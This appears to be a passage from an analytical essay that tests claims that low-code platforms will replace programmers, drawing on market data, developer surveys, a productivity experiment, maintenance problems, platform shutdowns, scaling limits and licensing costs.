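The third premise of the obsolescence argument is that business staff will build business applications themselves. The ideal test would be a count of all the applications companies built in a given year, recording who built each one and with what tools, but no such count seems to exist. There is plenty of market research, much of it paid for by vendors, and a few surveys and experiments address the question more directly.

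### The vendors and their customers

In the 2010s most low-code revenue came from selling to professional developers. Rymer (2017), in *The Forrester Wave™: Low-Code Development Platforms For AD&D Pros, Q4 2017*, compared 13 platforms and rated Appian, Kony, Mendix, OutSystems and Salesforce highest. He included only vendors that sold mainly to professionals, but he also reported that such vendors took most of the revenue in the whole low-code market. One or two vendors serving citizen developers had substantial sales, and the rest were small. Rymer estimated that Salesforce's platform had more than 100,000 paying customers. Appian, which in 2017 became the first low-code vendor to go public, had 330 enterprise customers.

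Low-code companies attracted investors and buyers. Mendix raised $13 million in its first venture capital round in 2011, and in August 2018 the German engineering group Siemens agreed to buy it for about $700 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mendix* (2021). OutSystems raised $360 million from KKR and Goldman Sachs the same year. The largest software companies also entered the market. Microsoft launched PowerApps in 2015, and by March 2019 Forrester ranked it among the leaders with OutSystems and Mendix, according to GCcollab's *Low Code Application Development*, a Canadian government paper. Google launched App Maker and Amazon launched Honeycode, but each company later closed its product.

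When the pandemic sent office staff home, companies needed digital versions of their paper forms and approvals. Gartner credited remote working with raising low-code sales in 2020 even as companies cut other costs. Its figures show that sales grew 23% that year, to $11.3 billion, and it expected the same growth rate in 2021. The figures begin in 2019, so they cannot show whether the pandemic made sales grow faster than before.

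### What the revenue figures measure

In February 2021 Gartner forecast low-code sales of $13.8 billion for the year. In December 2022, Gartner (2022) put the 2021 total at $18.5 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from integration platforms, which connect one system to another and were not included in the earlier table. Without their $4.7 billion, the 2021 total is $13.8 billion, matching the forecast.

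| Product type (sales in $ millions) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (forecast) | 2024 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-code application platforms | 6,324 | 7,968 | 9,960 | 12,351 |
| Integration platforms | 4,680 | 5,668 | 6,668 | 7,838 |
| Business process automation | 2,416 | 2,585 | 2,761 | 2,940 |
| Robotic process automation | 2,350 | 2,892 | 3,401 | 3,879 |
| Multiexperience development platforms | 2,081 | 2,508 | 2,999 | 3,563 |
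| Citizen automation and development platforms | 554 | 732 | 953 | 1,232 |
| Other | 92 | 109 | 126 | 146 |
| Total | 18,497 | 22,462 | 26,869 | 31,949 |

Only about a third of the 2021 total was spent on low-code platforms in the sense used here. The rest included robotic process automation, which imitates a person clicking and typing in other programs, so a company can spend a lot on it without building an application. Products that Gartner classed as meant for citizen developers made up 3% of sales in 2021. That understates what business staff used, because they also work on the general platforms in the first row, where Gartner puts no-code products. In the same release, Gartner estimated that people outside formal IT departments made up 60% of the users of low-code tools in 2021. It is hard to estimate from these two figures who built what.

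Even exact revenue figures for low-code platforms could not establish what share of software was built on them. Companies pay for licences, and may pay the same whether their staff build five apps or 500. Calculating the share would also require a comparable sales figure for hand-written software, which doesn't exist because the main cost of that software is wages and many of the tools are free.

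The newest estimates of the market's size also disagree. In October 2026 ToolJet, a low-code vendor, collected two figures for the 2026 market, $31.6 billion from Mordor Intelligence and $48.9 billion from Fortune Business Insights. GII, which sells market research, lists a third estimate for that year, $52.5 billion. The highest is two-thirds above the lowest, presumably because the firms count different products.

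### How much professional developers used them

The most informative survey, by the research firm SlashData, asked software developers around the world how much of their development work they did with low-code or no-code tools, rather than whether they had ever used one. SlashData's *Who is using low-code / no-code tools?* gives the results from early 2022 and excludes people who were unsure of the answer. The survey had 16,045 respondents, according to TechRepublic, and included students and hobbyists as well as professionals.

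Of the professionals, 46% used the tools for some of their work. Dice's *Are Developers Actually Relying on Low-Code and No-Code Tools?* reports that 19% of professionals used them for less than a quarter of their work and 4% for three-quarters or more, which leaves 23% in between. TechRepublic mistook the 19% for the share of their coding that professionals did with the tools.

If every developer does an equal amount of work, the same numbers give rough bounds on the tools' share of professional development work in 2022. Putting everyone at the bottom of their band gives 0.23 × 25% + 0.04 × 75%, or about 9%. Putting everyone at the top gives 0.19 × 25% + 0.23 × 75% + 0.04 × 100%, or 26%. A share in this range is substantial, though SlashData still described the tools' likeliest role as "an occasional adjunct to existing coding tools".

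Developers with more than ten years' experience were the least likely to use the tools at all, and the heaviest users tended to have between three and ten years. SlashData suggested that senior developers used them less because they get more complex work and can already do the simple parts quickly by hand. In North America, 19% of developers used the tools for more than half of their work, almost double the world average of 10%.

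*The rise of low-code / no-code development platforms* (Bicaj, 2024) compared the 2022 results with a SlashData survey from the third quarter of 2023. The share of all developers using the tools rose from 46% to 57%, and the share using them for at least a quarter of their work rose from 26% to 32%. Some of this use has little to do with business applications. The highest rates were in virtual reality (78%) and games (66%), where "low-code" probably includes the visual editors in game-making software. The lowest rates, at 52%, were among developers working on web applications and server-side software, which is closer to what the platforms in this history were meant to replace.

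Most of the low-code users in an OutSystems survey of 860 developers also wrote in traditional languages, according to Slashdot's *Low-Code and No-Code Are Making Developers' Jobs Better*. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but none of it supports premise 3, because it concerns developers who added a tool, and the premise requires people who were never developers to take over the work.

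### Counting citizen developers

Developer surveys are bound to miss most citizen developers. An accounts clerk who builds an expenses app does not think of herself as a developer and is unlikely to answer such a survey. The students and hobbyists in SlashData's surveys are a poor proxy for workers like her. *The Rise of the Builder* (Bollmann-Dodd, 2026) announced that SlashData's latest survey would include "builders" for the first time, meaning people without a developer's background who make software with AI tools. This change came too late to measure the citizen developers of the 2010s.

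In February 2021 Gartner reported that 41% of people outside IT customised or built "data or technology solutions". The number is so high that it must include much more than app-building. In a company of 10,000 people with 500 in IT, 300 of them developers, it would mean about 3,900 people, or 13 for every developer. Yet Gartner predicted that citizen developers in large companies would outnumber professionals by four to one by 2026, according to Kissflow's *What Gartner Says About the Rise of the Citizen Developer*. Most of the 41% were presumably preparing reports or adjusting software that someone else had built.

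Salesforce suggested lower use in the same year, citing a study that had found application development by business users "still nascent". It presented this as an opportunity, so it was not exactly making a reluctant admission, but a vendor with many active citizen developers would normally have advertised them.

Rymer had explained in 2017 why progress might be slow. Professionals wanted many features and plenty of control, and those features made the platforms confusing for everybody else. He expected most business users to be overwhelmed, except those who already did development work inside a business department, whom he regarded as professionals in training. Many companies bought a platform for their developers and then invited business staff to help design and test the apps. Some vendors were adding simpler tools for beginners, whose work a developer could incorporate into a larger project.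 Gartner noted under its revenue table that a product without code may still require specialist skills, because configuring it can be complicated.

When business staff built software alone, it was mostly small and for internal use. Gartner says citizen platforms are typically used to automate workflows, make web forms, move data between online services, and produce reports and charts. These tasks suit a builder who knows the process well and whose colleagues will tolerate a rough first version. TrackVia, one of the vendors in Rymer's comparison, built its business on this pattern. It looked for a group that the IT department had neglected, often in operations, helped that group build a first app quickly, and only then approached the developers about larger apps.

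In one well-known example, Samit Saini, a security officer at Heathrow Airport, used PowerApps to replace a paper phrasebook officers used to communicate with passengers. Microsoft publicised the case heavily, so it is hardly typical, but the app suited the tool well because it held reference material, was easy to check, and was built by someone who knew exactly what his colleagues needed. Saini later moved into Heathrow's IT department, which fits Rymer's phrase about professionals in training.

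Premise 3 therefore holds for some departmental tools, many of which would otherwise have been spreadsheets or paper. There is no good evidence that business staff took over most of the applications that developers used to build.

### Why vendors' surveys give higher figures

Readers of the trade press in these years would have thought adoption was higher. Mendix announced in 2021 that 77% of enterprises in six countries had adopted low-code. In 2025, according to ITPro, the low-code vendor App Builder found that 95% of firms had used low-code or no-code tools in the past year. Independent research can produce high figures too. ITPro cites a 2024 Forrester finding that 88% of developers were using low-code platforms, far above SlashData's 57% a year earlier.

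Much of the gap comes from what the surveys count. A company counts as an adopter once one team uses one tool. If a company has 20 departments, and each has a 7% chance of using low-code independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93^20, or 77%. Mendix's headline figure could therefore reflect very light use. The adoption rate also depends on whether unfinished implementations count. In Mendix's 2022 survey, VentureBeat reports, 22% of public bodies had implemented low-code and another 57% had begun or were midway, so their adoption rate was either 22% or 79%.

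The choice of respondents also pushes the adoption figures up. Mendix surveyed 2,205 people in 2021, including IT professionals and developers. Mendix's *The Low-Code Perspective* (2024) surveyed 2,000 senior technical managers and executives at companies with at least 1,500 employees. Companies of that size have more departments where someone might be using a tool, and senior staff are more likely to know what the company has bought than how much anyone builds with it. Salesforce's finding that 83% of IT leaders planned to use more low-code came from a five-day survey of 100 American managers, who may not have carried out those plans.

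The results also tend to suit the sponsor. Flatlogic, which sells AI app generation, reported in *Starting Web App in 2025 Research Results* (2025) that only 6.3% of respondents used visual low-code or no-code tools to start a web application, while 38% started with an AI generator. App Builder's 95% figure is from the same year. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so both figures may be accurate, but neither represents the whole market.

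### How much faster the platforms were

Even if business staff built little, the platforms could still eliminate jobs by making professional developers faster. Domingues, Monte and Marinho, in *Metrics in Low-Code Agile Software Development*, quote two vendors, OutSystems and Genio, promising a tenfold gain in almost the same words. When they searched the academic literature up to 2024, they found only 17 studies that measured low-code development and met their criteria. Those studies used such different measures that their results are difficult to compare.

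For its 2017 comparison, Forrester surveyed 41 managers of development teams. When asked about problems with traditional coding, 30 chose the difficulty of delivering on time, and only 13 chose a lack of qualified staff. When asked whether low-code had addressed their problems, 22 reported significant improvement, 17 notable improvement and one marginal improvement, while none reported no improvement. But the vendors had recruited the respondents from among their own customers, and vendors do not offer customers whose projects failed as references. The managers also gave opinions rather than measurements of hours worked, so their answers cannot support a claim such as a tenfold increase in speed.

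The best direct comparison is a controlled experiment in Almeida (2021), *Produtividade no desenvolvimento de software*. Two experienced developers built the same web application for managing projects, tasks and users, one with OutSystems and the other with Django, a free toolkit for writing websites in Python. Both worked from the same detailed specification, which included drawings of the screens, and Almeida recorded the sessions on video. In a second phase, each developer changed the finished application, such as by letting several people share a task and adding pages of performance indicators.

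| Hours of work | Hand-written (Django) | Low-code (OutSystems) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New app, features only | 22.8 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| New app, with setup and other tasks | 38.4 | 11.9 | 3.2 |
| Changes, features only | 9.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Changes, with testing | 9.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The platform was about three times as fast throughout. Some of the time saved came from login and logout, which took no time in OutSystems because every new project includes them. Creating the project and its database took 32 minutes, while the Django developer spent more than 15 hours on setup and related tasks. A team that regularly used Django would probably have much of that ready from an earlier project. Solita's *I challenged low-code with code* (2021), written by a developer who had used OutSystems, makes a similar objection. It argues that free components can do many of the same jobs, so a platform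 should be compared with a programmer who uses them.

Almeida had only one developer for each tool, so he could not separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the person. He acknowledged that the developers' different profiles might have biased the results. He also left the quality of the two apps out of the calculation. According to Domingues and colleagues, when Trigo, Varajão and Almeida published the experiment as an article, they added a quality score and still found low-code significantly faster.

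The design also leaves out most of what Brooks called the essential work, because the developers received a finished specification before timing began. If building takes half the effort of a project and becomes three times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.5 times as fast. Both participants were professionals, so the result does not carry over to business staff. Kermanchi (2022), in *Developer Experience in Low-Code Versus Traditional Development Platforms*, compared Salesforce's visual tool with its programming language and found that past programming experience strongly influenced how well people did.

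Comparisons across many projects show somewhat larger gains. WebRatio's *Low-Code and digital innovation* reports an analysis by the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which measures software in function points, a unit for how much a program does for its users. Each point took 8.3 hours to develop in languages such as Java and 1.8 hours with low-code, a ratio of 4.6. But these were different projects, and companies may well choose low-code for the easier ones. WebRatio, itself a vendor, presented the ratio as a "460% decrease" in costs, but going from 8.3 hours to 1.8 is a decrease of 78%.

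SAP (2025) advertised a threefold gain in speed and 59% less effort for its platform, SAP Build. GigaOm's *SAP Build vs Custom Development* states that SAP commissioned the benchmark, and by then the product combined low-code with ordinary coding and AI assistance. A 59% saving in effort means the same people could build about 2.4 times as much, which is close to Almeida's result. A threefold gain is a reasonable estimate for skilled people building a well-specified business app, but tenfold is too high, except perhaps for unusually repetitive work.

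### Whether the forecasts came true

Gartner forecast that citizen developers would build at least 25% of new business applications by 2014. The forecast cannot be checked because it lacked a baseline and a stable definition of a citizen developer, and nobody counted the applications.

The forecast that low-code would account for more than 65% of application development activity by 2024 was almost certainly too high. In late 2023, 25% of the developers SlashData surveyed used the tools for less than a quarter of their work, and 32% used them for a quarter or more. Counting each group at the top of its range, low-code made up at most 0.25 × 25% + 1 × 32%, or about 38%, of developers' work. To bring the total to 65%, business staff would have had to do about three-quarters as much development as all the developers combined, all of it with low-code. "Activity" might mean something other than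 working time, but it is hard to think of a sensible meaning that would close so large a gap.

The 70% forecast for 2025 is unmeasurable for a different reason. If a single low-code form is enough for an application to "use" the technologies, the forecast may well have come true. Surveys of companies and developers cannot show whether it did, because their results cannot be converted into a share of applications. Vendors also strengthened the forecast as they repeated it. Mendix's *Low-Code Software Development* (2022) gave it as 70% of applications "built with" the technologies, and a reader of that version could reasonably expect hand-written business software to be disappearing by 2025.

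## Changing and maintaining an app without its source code

The forecasts of the 2010s were about new applications, but a company may use an app for years and will probably want to change it. Part of premise 4 of the obsolescence argument is the assumption that companies can maintain and change their apps without programmers. Requests for changes also test premise 2, that the platforms remove the coding bottleneck for most business applications, because a builder often discovers what a platform cannot do only when a colleague asks for it.

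Maintenance consists of repairing faults, adapting an app to changes in its surroundings and adding functions. The laptop-loan app will need all three. When the chief executive's request has gone unapproved for a month, somebody has to repair the approval rule. If the personnel department moves to a new database that keeps managers in a different field, somebody has to adjust the connector, or new recruits will have no manager in the People table. If the app is a success, the equipment desk staff will want to use it to lend projectors too, which will affect every screen, filter and message designed only for laptops.

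### Version history, tests and debuggers

Professional developers have tools for making such changes safely, and most of the tools work on text. Developers can search readable source code for every line that mentions the due date. They keep a version history, usually with a free program called Git, which records who changed each line and when, and lets them restore an earlier version. They write automated tests, which run the program and compare the results with the expected ones. For the laptop app, one test might request an eight-day loan and check that the app approves it, while another requests 18 days and checks that the manager gets a message. When something still goes wrong, they use a debugger to pause the program at a chosen point and inspect the values it is using.

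The 2023 thesis *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* points out that source code is harder to get at on a low-code platform, because many platforms generate it only when they need it. The builder works with the visual model, which is easier to read than code but often unsuitable for tools that search and compare text, so the vendor has to supply equivalents. Many vendors did supply tools for debugging, deploying and monitoring apps, and some way of testing logic that the builder had added, according to *An Empirical Study of Developer Discussions on Low-Code Software Development Challenges* (Alamin, Malakar and colleagues, 2021). Citizen developers may have benefited less from these tools than professionals did. The C# thesis includes a simple debugger and a simplified form of Git that its author built specifically for citizen developers.

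Some products lacked basic safeguards for changing an app. In 2020, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, opened a no-code platform called Honeycode. Changes to an app went live immediately, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Honeycode*. This was convenient, but it meant that mistakes went live immediately too. The technology news site DevClass quotes someone who claimed to have been an engineer on Honeycode in 2017 and recalled that it had neither version control nor testing.

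Microsoft was slow to add these tools to Power Apps. The platform saved a canvas app, the type in which the builder places each element freely on the screen, as a single binary file that people could not read. Git could show that the file had changed but not how. In about January 2021, Microsoft released a tool that unpacked the file into text, so developers could compare two versions of a formula line by line. It later abandoned that text format, and it warns that apps saved in it do not convert directly to the current one. In November 2024, nine years after the launch of PowerApps, Microsoft previewed a built-in connection to Git that stores apps in a readable form (Microsoft, 2024). Builders could view an app's source in the editor from 30 September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Manage your source code for canvas apps* (2025).

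The Git connection still differs from what a developer would expect. When the connection left preview, Microsoft said that editing a canvas app's source files directly in the repository, which holds the version history, was still to come. According to Microsoft's instructions, builders must also publish the app before they can record a change there. Professional teams usually have a colleague review a change before users see it. To do that here, a company needs a separate copy of the app for development, which a citizen developer may not think to set up.

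Power Apps has an automated testing tool called Test Studio, which can record a builder using an app and replay the same steps later. In its manual, Microsoft warns that checking old features after each change can eventually take longer than developing new ones. The company then produced a more ambitious tool, Test Engine, but now plans to remove it and refers users to sample tests for Playwright, a tool that programmers use to operate web browsers automatically. Collab365's *Microsoft adds open-source Playwright tests for Power Apps including AI-built ones* explains that the samples use TypeScript, an ordinary programming language, though an AI assistant can help write the tests. Builders who follow Microsoft's advice will therefore have to maintain test code, even though their apps were supposed to need hardly any code.

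According to Collab365, most citizen builders had previously tested an app by opening the preview and asking a few colleagues to try it. That is probably enough for the laptop app on the first day. A year later, when somebody extends the limit from 14 days to 21, nobody is likely to retest the chief executive's case.

Alamin and colleagues suggest that low-code apps need less testing because the vendor has already tested the components. That is fair for standard components such as a date picker or a login page. But the vendor doesn't know a company's own rules, such as lending each laptop to only one person at a time, so it can't have tested whether the app enforces them.

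### Where builders got stuck

The best evidence on the limits of the platforms comes from questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For their 2021 study, Alamin and colleagues collected every question about nine leading platforms from July 2008 to May 2020, except those that other users had voted down. This left about 4,800 posts, made up of 3,597 questions and 1,188 accepted answers. They grouped the posts with a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together, then read samples from each group to name it, ending up with 13 topics.

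About 40% of the questions concerned customisation, meaning attempts to change the built-in behaviour of a screen or rule. People wanted drop-down lists that changed with an earlier choice, or a different page layout. One person asked how to change the time zone in Google App Maker. Another 17% of the questions were about links to other systems.

Suppose the equipment desk wants the due date to turn red as soon as a borrower picks a loan of more than 14 days. If the platform has a setting for this, the change takes a minute. Otherwise, the builder has to write code or tell the equipment desk that it cannot be done. In the study, questions about making an app react to what the user does were the hardest to resolve, and 75.9% of them had no accepted answer. That figure is prominent in the paper's summary but applies to only one of the 13 topics. Across all 13, 67% of questions had no accepted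 answer.

Alamin, Uddin and colleagues repeated their earlier study on a larger scale in *Developer Discussion Topics on the Adoption and Barriers of Low Code* (2022). They covered 38 platforms and 26,763 questions up to May 2021, and found 40 topics. Customisation was still the largest category, at 30%. A new category, platform maintenance, accounted for 14% and included installing updates, managing outside libraries, testing and publishing new versions.

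The larger study also shows which problems strangers could help with. Questions about ordinary database queries did best, with askers accepting an answer in 54% of cases, typically within two hours. For questions about publishing an app or using outside libraries, the figure was 30%, and the typical waits were 12 hours and almost 19 hours respectively. Millions of people know how to query a database, but only a vendor's customers know how its platform publishes apps. A company that gives up ordinary source code therefore loses much of this free help. Alamin and colleagues think better documentation from the vendors would solve many of the problems.

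### How much the forum studies can show

The 40% is a share of the problems people reported on Stack Overflow, not of all the changes they tried to make. People post there when they are stuck, and a builder who changes the wording of a reminder in two minutes has no reason to post. Accepted answers are also an imperfect measure of whether a problem was solved, because only the person who asked can accept one, and some people solve the problem and never come back.

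Many questions on any subject lack an accepted answer, so the low-code figures need a comparison. The 2022 paper provides one but seems to have reversed its low-code figure. It reports that 41% of low-code questions have no accepted answer, the lowest share of seven fields, and presents this as a good result. But the 26,763 questions had 11,010 accepted answers, which means that 41% had one and 59% did not. The paper's separate results for the 40 topics support this correction, since at least 46% of the questions in every topic lack an accepted answer.

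| Subject of the questions | Share without an accepted answer |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 68% |
| Internet-connected devices | 64% |
| Big data | 60% |
| Low-code platforms (corrected) | 59% |
| Mobile apps | 52% |
| All of Stack Overflow | 49% |
| Security | 48% |
| Programs that do several things at once | 44% |

After the correction, low-code questions are somewhat harder to resolve than the site's average question and about as hard as questions on big data. This is a poor result for products marketed as simple, but much less dramatic than the 75.9% figure.

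The people asking these questions were also not typical citizen developers. About 30% of the questions in the larger study were about Salesforce, and the search terms included Apex, the language for programming Salesforce's platform. Many of the askers were evidently developers writing code. A nurse building a ward rota would more likely ask a colleague or use the vendor's own forum. Stack Overflow is also a poor guide to how often apps need maintenance. In a sample of 900 questions from the 2021 study, only 2.6% came from people maintaining a finished app, but the site discourages questions that are not about coding.

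Luo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and Challenges of Low-Code Development*, read 73 posts from Stack Overflow and 228 from Reddit and recorded every advantage and drawback that people mentioned. Advantages were mentioned 210 times and drawbacks 96 times. The advantages included faster development, with 65 mentions. Among the drawbacks, 21 mentions concerned the effort of learning a platform, 13 its price and 11 the lack of customisation, although six others praised the customisation. Lack of access to the source code came up four times, and difficult maintenance and vendor lock-in three times each.

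The numbers are likely this low because many of the people posting had not yet had to maintain an app, though it may also be, less likely, that maintenance is rarely a problem. Two-thirds of the posts came from one Reddit forum, No Code, where people presumably like the tools and often discuss which one to start with. Someone choosing a platform can judge how quickly it produces a first version, but will not know for a few years what the app is like to maintain.

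These studies show what happens to apps that run into a platform's limits, but they don't measure what proportion of apps do, and premise 2 depends on that proportion. Five of the posts that Luo and colleagues read stated directly that complex problems still require code. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for apps with standard forms and approvals whose users are willing to do without a feature now and then. Colleagues who depend on an app will request changes for years, and any request may require something the vendor did not foresee.

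### Maintenance that the vendor does

A managed platform also removes some maintenance work. If a developer had written the laptop app in Python, somebody would have to update the server's operating system, move to new versions of Python and the database, and replace any library found to have a security flaw, even if nobody ever asked for a new feature. On Power Apps, Microsoft does nearly all of this work for every customer at once. When AWS introduced another platform, App Studio, in July 2024, it promised to handle "all the deployment, operations, and maintenance".

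The promise is roughly true of the servers but not of the app. In December 2024 Microsoft announced that, starting the following February, it would move every remaining canvas app to a new analysis engine, the part of Power Apps that checks and loads an app's formulas. Owners did not have to do the upgrade themselves, but Microsoft's *Test your canvas apps* (2024) advised them to check beforehand that their apps still worked. The owner of the laptop app would have had about two months to test it, even though nobody in the company had changed it.

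A company with its own source code could have postponed such an upgrade, but companies that keep postponing upgrades end up running old software with known security flaws. A small app without a developer is probably safer with compulsory upgrades on the vendor's timetable, because otherwise it might never be upgraded. This works as long as the vendor keeps running the platform.

### Two platforms that closed

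Google released App Maker to the public in 2016. On 27 January 2020, Google (2020) announced that it would shut the product down because of low usage. Customers could create new apps until 15 April and edit existing ones until 19 January 2021, when all the apps would stop working. Google said customers could not move their apps directly to another platform because of the "specific source code" that App Maker used. It sent each customer's administrator a list of the company's apps, with each app's creator and the date of its last change. The list would have been useful to any IT department that had lost track of the apps or found that their creators had left.

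Honeycode had an even shorter life. Amazon released it as a beta in June 2020, and it never left beta. DevClass reported that its forum attracted only a handful of new topics a month. In the summer of 2023 Amazon stopped accepting new customers and told existing ones that their apps would work until 29 February 2024. One customer replied that their "company's entire infrastructure was built around AWS Honeycode".

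If the company had built its laptop-loan app on either platform, this is what it would have had left:

| Part of the app | App Maker | Honeycode |
|---|---|---|
| Records of people, laptops and loans | Stay in the company's own Google database | The owner can export them as plain tables; Amazon deletes its copy on 30 April 2024 |
| Links between the tables | Stay in the database | The owner has to set them up again |
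| Screens | The owner can export a description, but cannot run it elsewhere | Lost |
| Approval rule and overdue reminder | The owner can export a description, but cannot run it elsewhere | Lost, along with the formulas |
| The working app | Stops on 19 January 2021 | Stops after 29 February 2024 |

In the App Maker case, the company still has a record of who has which laptop. But if a laptop is due back on 25 January 2021, nobody gets a reminder on the 26th, because the reminder was part of the app. The equipment desk also cannot look up the loan in the app, and has to find someone who can query the database.

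Google suggested three replacements. AppSheet, a no-code platform it had recently acquired, could connect to the same database, so a citizen developer could rebuild the screens and rules without re-entering data. App Engine runs ordinary programs, so the company would need a developer to write one. Google Forms could replace an app that only collected information, but the laptop app also has to check which laptops are free. Whoever built the new app could at least look up the old rules in the exported description.

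The Honeycode customer has less to start from. In a letter quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon's Honeycode No-Code App Builder Is No-More* (2023), Amazon told customers that they could export their data but that "formulas will not export". If the 14-day limit existed only in a formula, somebody would have to copy it down before the end of February. Amazon said it was helping customers move to a tool of their choice and would not charge them for using Honeycode after 31 July 2023. Retool, a competing low-code vendor, also published instructions for loading the exported tables into its own product, beginning with a command to type into a terminal. A citizen developer who chose Honeycode to avoid programming might well have needed a colleague's help with that command.

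These are extreme cases of vendor lock-in, and larger platforms with many paying customers are much less likely to disappear. But customers could not easily have predicted the closures from the vendors' size, since Google and Amazon are two of the largest technology companies. App Maker was also one of the nine platforms that Alamin and colleagues chose because analysts, researchers and the press consistently named them among the leaders. In their data, questions about App Maker fell sharply after January 2020 because of Google's announcement, and some of the remaining ones came from people looking for an alternative.

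Hand-written software also depends on vendors. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it was winding down or restricting more than 20 cloud services and features, including some with few users (InfoQ, 2025). Many of these were tools for professional developers. A developer whose hosting service closes may need weeks to move a program, but its screens and rules still exist as text and can usually run elsewhere after some changes. The laptop app's owner would have to rebuild the screens and rules.

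### What maintenance costs

There seem to be no measurements of what low-code apps cost to maintain over several years. The forum studies recorded complaints and waiting times, not working hours or bills. The posts that Luo and colleagues read contain 18 remarks that low-code lowers costs and 13 that it is expensive, often because vendors charge per user, but these are opinions. One commenter in the Slashdot discussion about Honeycode wrote that their workplace's low-code platform was expensive but delivered internal tools faster than hiring more developers would have.

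In the second phase of Almeida's experiment, the nearest thing to a measurement, changes to the finished app took less than half as long with OutSystems as with Django. This suggests that routine changes are quicker on a low-code platform, at least for a professional. But both developers were changing apps they had just built and remembered well. The comparison also leaves out licence fees, upgrades and the risk of having to rebuild the app on another platform.

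Rebuilding a small app may be manageable. In the same experiment, the OutSystems developer built the original laptop-loan app in less than two working days, so a company that lost it could probably replace it within a week. A company with 50 such apps would face several months of work, with the timing set by the vendor. If business staff had built the apps assuming that nobody would ever need the code, the company would probably ask its developers to help.

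## Large workloads and connections to other systems

An app can outgrow its platform even if nobody changes it. The laptop-loan app gains rows every day, more departments start using it, and eventually someone wants it to exchange data with the finance system. Part of Premise 4 of the obsolescence argument is that companies can manage all this without programmers.

"Scale" here can mean more data and traffic for an app, more users who each need a paid licence, or more apps and builders across the company than anyone can coordinate. A platform may cope well with one of these and badly with another.

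### An overdue list with 12,000 loans

Power Apps normally leaves searching to the database. When the equipment desk opens its list of overdue laptops, the app translates the list's filter into a query, which the database runs to return only the matching records. Microsoft calls this delegation. If the database does not support even one part of the filter, Microsoft explains, Power Apps delegates none of it. The app instead fetches the first 500 records and applies the filter to those. The builder can raise this limit to a maximum of 2,000.

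Microsoft lists every condition in the original overdue filter as delegable, although support varies between databases. Suppose the company then lets managers keep a laptop for an extra week, and the builder adds an "if" to the filter to calculate each borrower's deadline. "If" is not on Microsoft's list, so the app has to do all the filtering itself.

A company that lends ten laptops every working day will have about 12,000 loans after five years. If the database returns the oldest first, the 500 loans the app reads cover only the first ten weeks, and the borrowers returned those laptops years ago. If 60 laptops are overdue today, all from recent loans, the screen will list none of them. At the highest setting the app reads 2,000 loans, which cover only the first ten months, so the list is still empty.

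Staff at the equipment desk would probably take an empty list as good news. According to Microsoft's *Delegation warnings, limits, and non-delegable functions*, people using an app aren't told that they may be seeing partial results. The builder sees a warning, a yellow triangle in the editor, but it appears even when the table is too small for the problem to matter. Some functions that copy records into the app's memory give no warning. If the builder had included the "if" from the start, the list would have been correct for ten weeks and then begun to miss loans.

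The same fault in the laptop picker would have the opposite effect. The app would find no open loan for a laptop that somebody borrowed last week and offer it to the next person. The average loan length could also be wrong, because the app might calculate it from only the first 500 loans.

Even a careful builder can run into this. In a support article, Microsoft describes a customer whose app retrieved only the first 2,000 rows and so missed records. The customer had used two operators that the documentation listed as delegable for text columns, but on a column that allowed several choices. The rules also depend on where the data is stored. According to Devaney's *SharePoint Delegation Cheat Sheet For Power Apps*, the "not" operator cannot be delegated when the data is in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. A filter for loans that are "not returned" could therefore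 fail.

Fixing this takes little code. The builder could calculate the real deadline when the loan begins and save it in its own column, so that the filter is a simple comparison again. Microsoft also suggests setting the limit to one record during testing, so that a list with a single row reveals the problem. A citizen developer can learn both techniques, but has to understand where the filtering happens, the kind of detail the visual editor was supposed to hide.

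### Salesforce's governor limits

Salesforce's limits work differently, by stopping the automation instead of shortening the answer. Many customers share the same servers, so Salesforce restricts how much work one customer's automation can do in a single transaction, meaning a run of steps without a pause. It calls these restrictions governor limits. Salesforce's *Avoid Flow Limits*, a lesson on the company's visual automation tool, gives the main ones:

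| What a transaction may do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Search the database | 100 queries |
| Read records | 50,000 |
| Send commands that add, change or delete records | 150 |
| Add, change or delete records | 10,000 |
| Use processor time | 10 seconds |

Salesforce (2025) sets the same limits for hand-written code on the platform. These limits seem to have changed little, since an older edition of Salesforce's manual gives the same four figures for queries and records. However, Combridge (2026) reports in *Top 10 Salesforce Winter ’27 Features for Developers* that the company is raising the memory allowance from 6 to 10 megabytes for immediate work and from 12 to 25 for background work.

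The lesson's example is a flow, Salesforce's term for an automation that a builder draws as a diagram. At the start of each quarter, it unticks a box on every contact in the company's database. It fails if there are more than 10,000 contacts, even if most of the boxes are already empty. Adding a filter so that the flow processes only contacts with ticked boxes will usually solve the problem.

The laptop app could fail in a similar way on Salesforce. If the morning reminder also recorded its date in each overdue loan, saving one loan at a time, it would use one command per loan. The flow would then work with 150 overdue laptops and fail with 151. The builder can prevent this by collecting the changes and saving them all with one command at the end. The failure is visible, so a company would probably notice it sooner than an overdue list with missing rows. Salesforce also undoes any changes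 the transaction has already made to its database.

Programmers have more ways around the limits. Code that runs in the background gets 200 queries and 60 seconds of processor time, and batch code can process up to 50 million records in small lots, with a fresh allowance for each lot. Someone using the visual tool can add a pause to start a new transaction, which helps with moderate jobs, but for very large ones the company may well need a programmer. Hand-written software elsewhere has limits too, but its owner can often buy a larger server or rewrite a slow query, while a Salesforce customer has to work within limits Salesforce sets.

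### Paying for more users

The cost of a low-code app often depends much more on how many people are allowed to use it than on how hard it was to build. *Microsoft increased Power Apps Premium licensing costs* (Asböck, 2026) reports that the American price of the main Power Apps licence rose from $20 to $22 per user per month on 1 September 2026, and from $12 to $14 for customers buying at least 2,000 licences.

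Custom software has no list price, so any comparison depends on assumptions. If a developer costs $100 an hour and spends 320 hours on the laptop app, including meetings, testing and the links to other systems, the app would cost $32,000 to build. Hosting and maintenance at $15,000 a year would bring the three-year total to $77,000. The 320 hours are a generous allowance, more than eight times what the Django developer needed in Almeida's experiment.

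| | 50 users | 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Power Apps licences, one year | $13,200 | $840,000 |
| Power Apps licences, three years | $39,600 | $2,520,000 |
| One custom app, three years | $77,000 | $77,000 |

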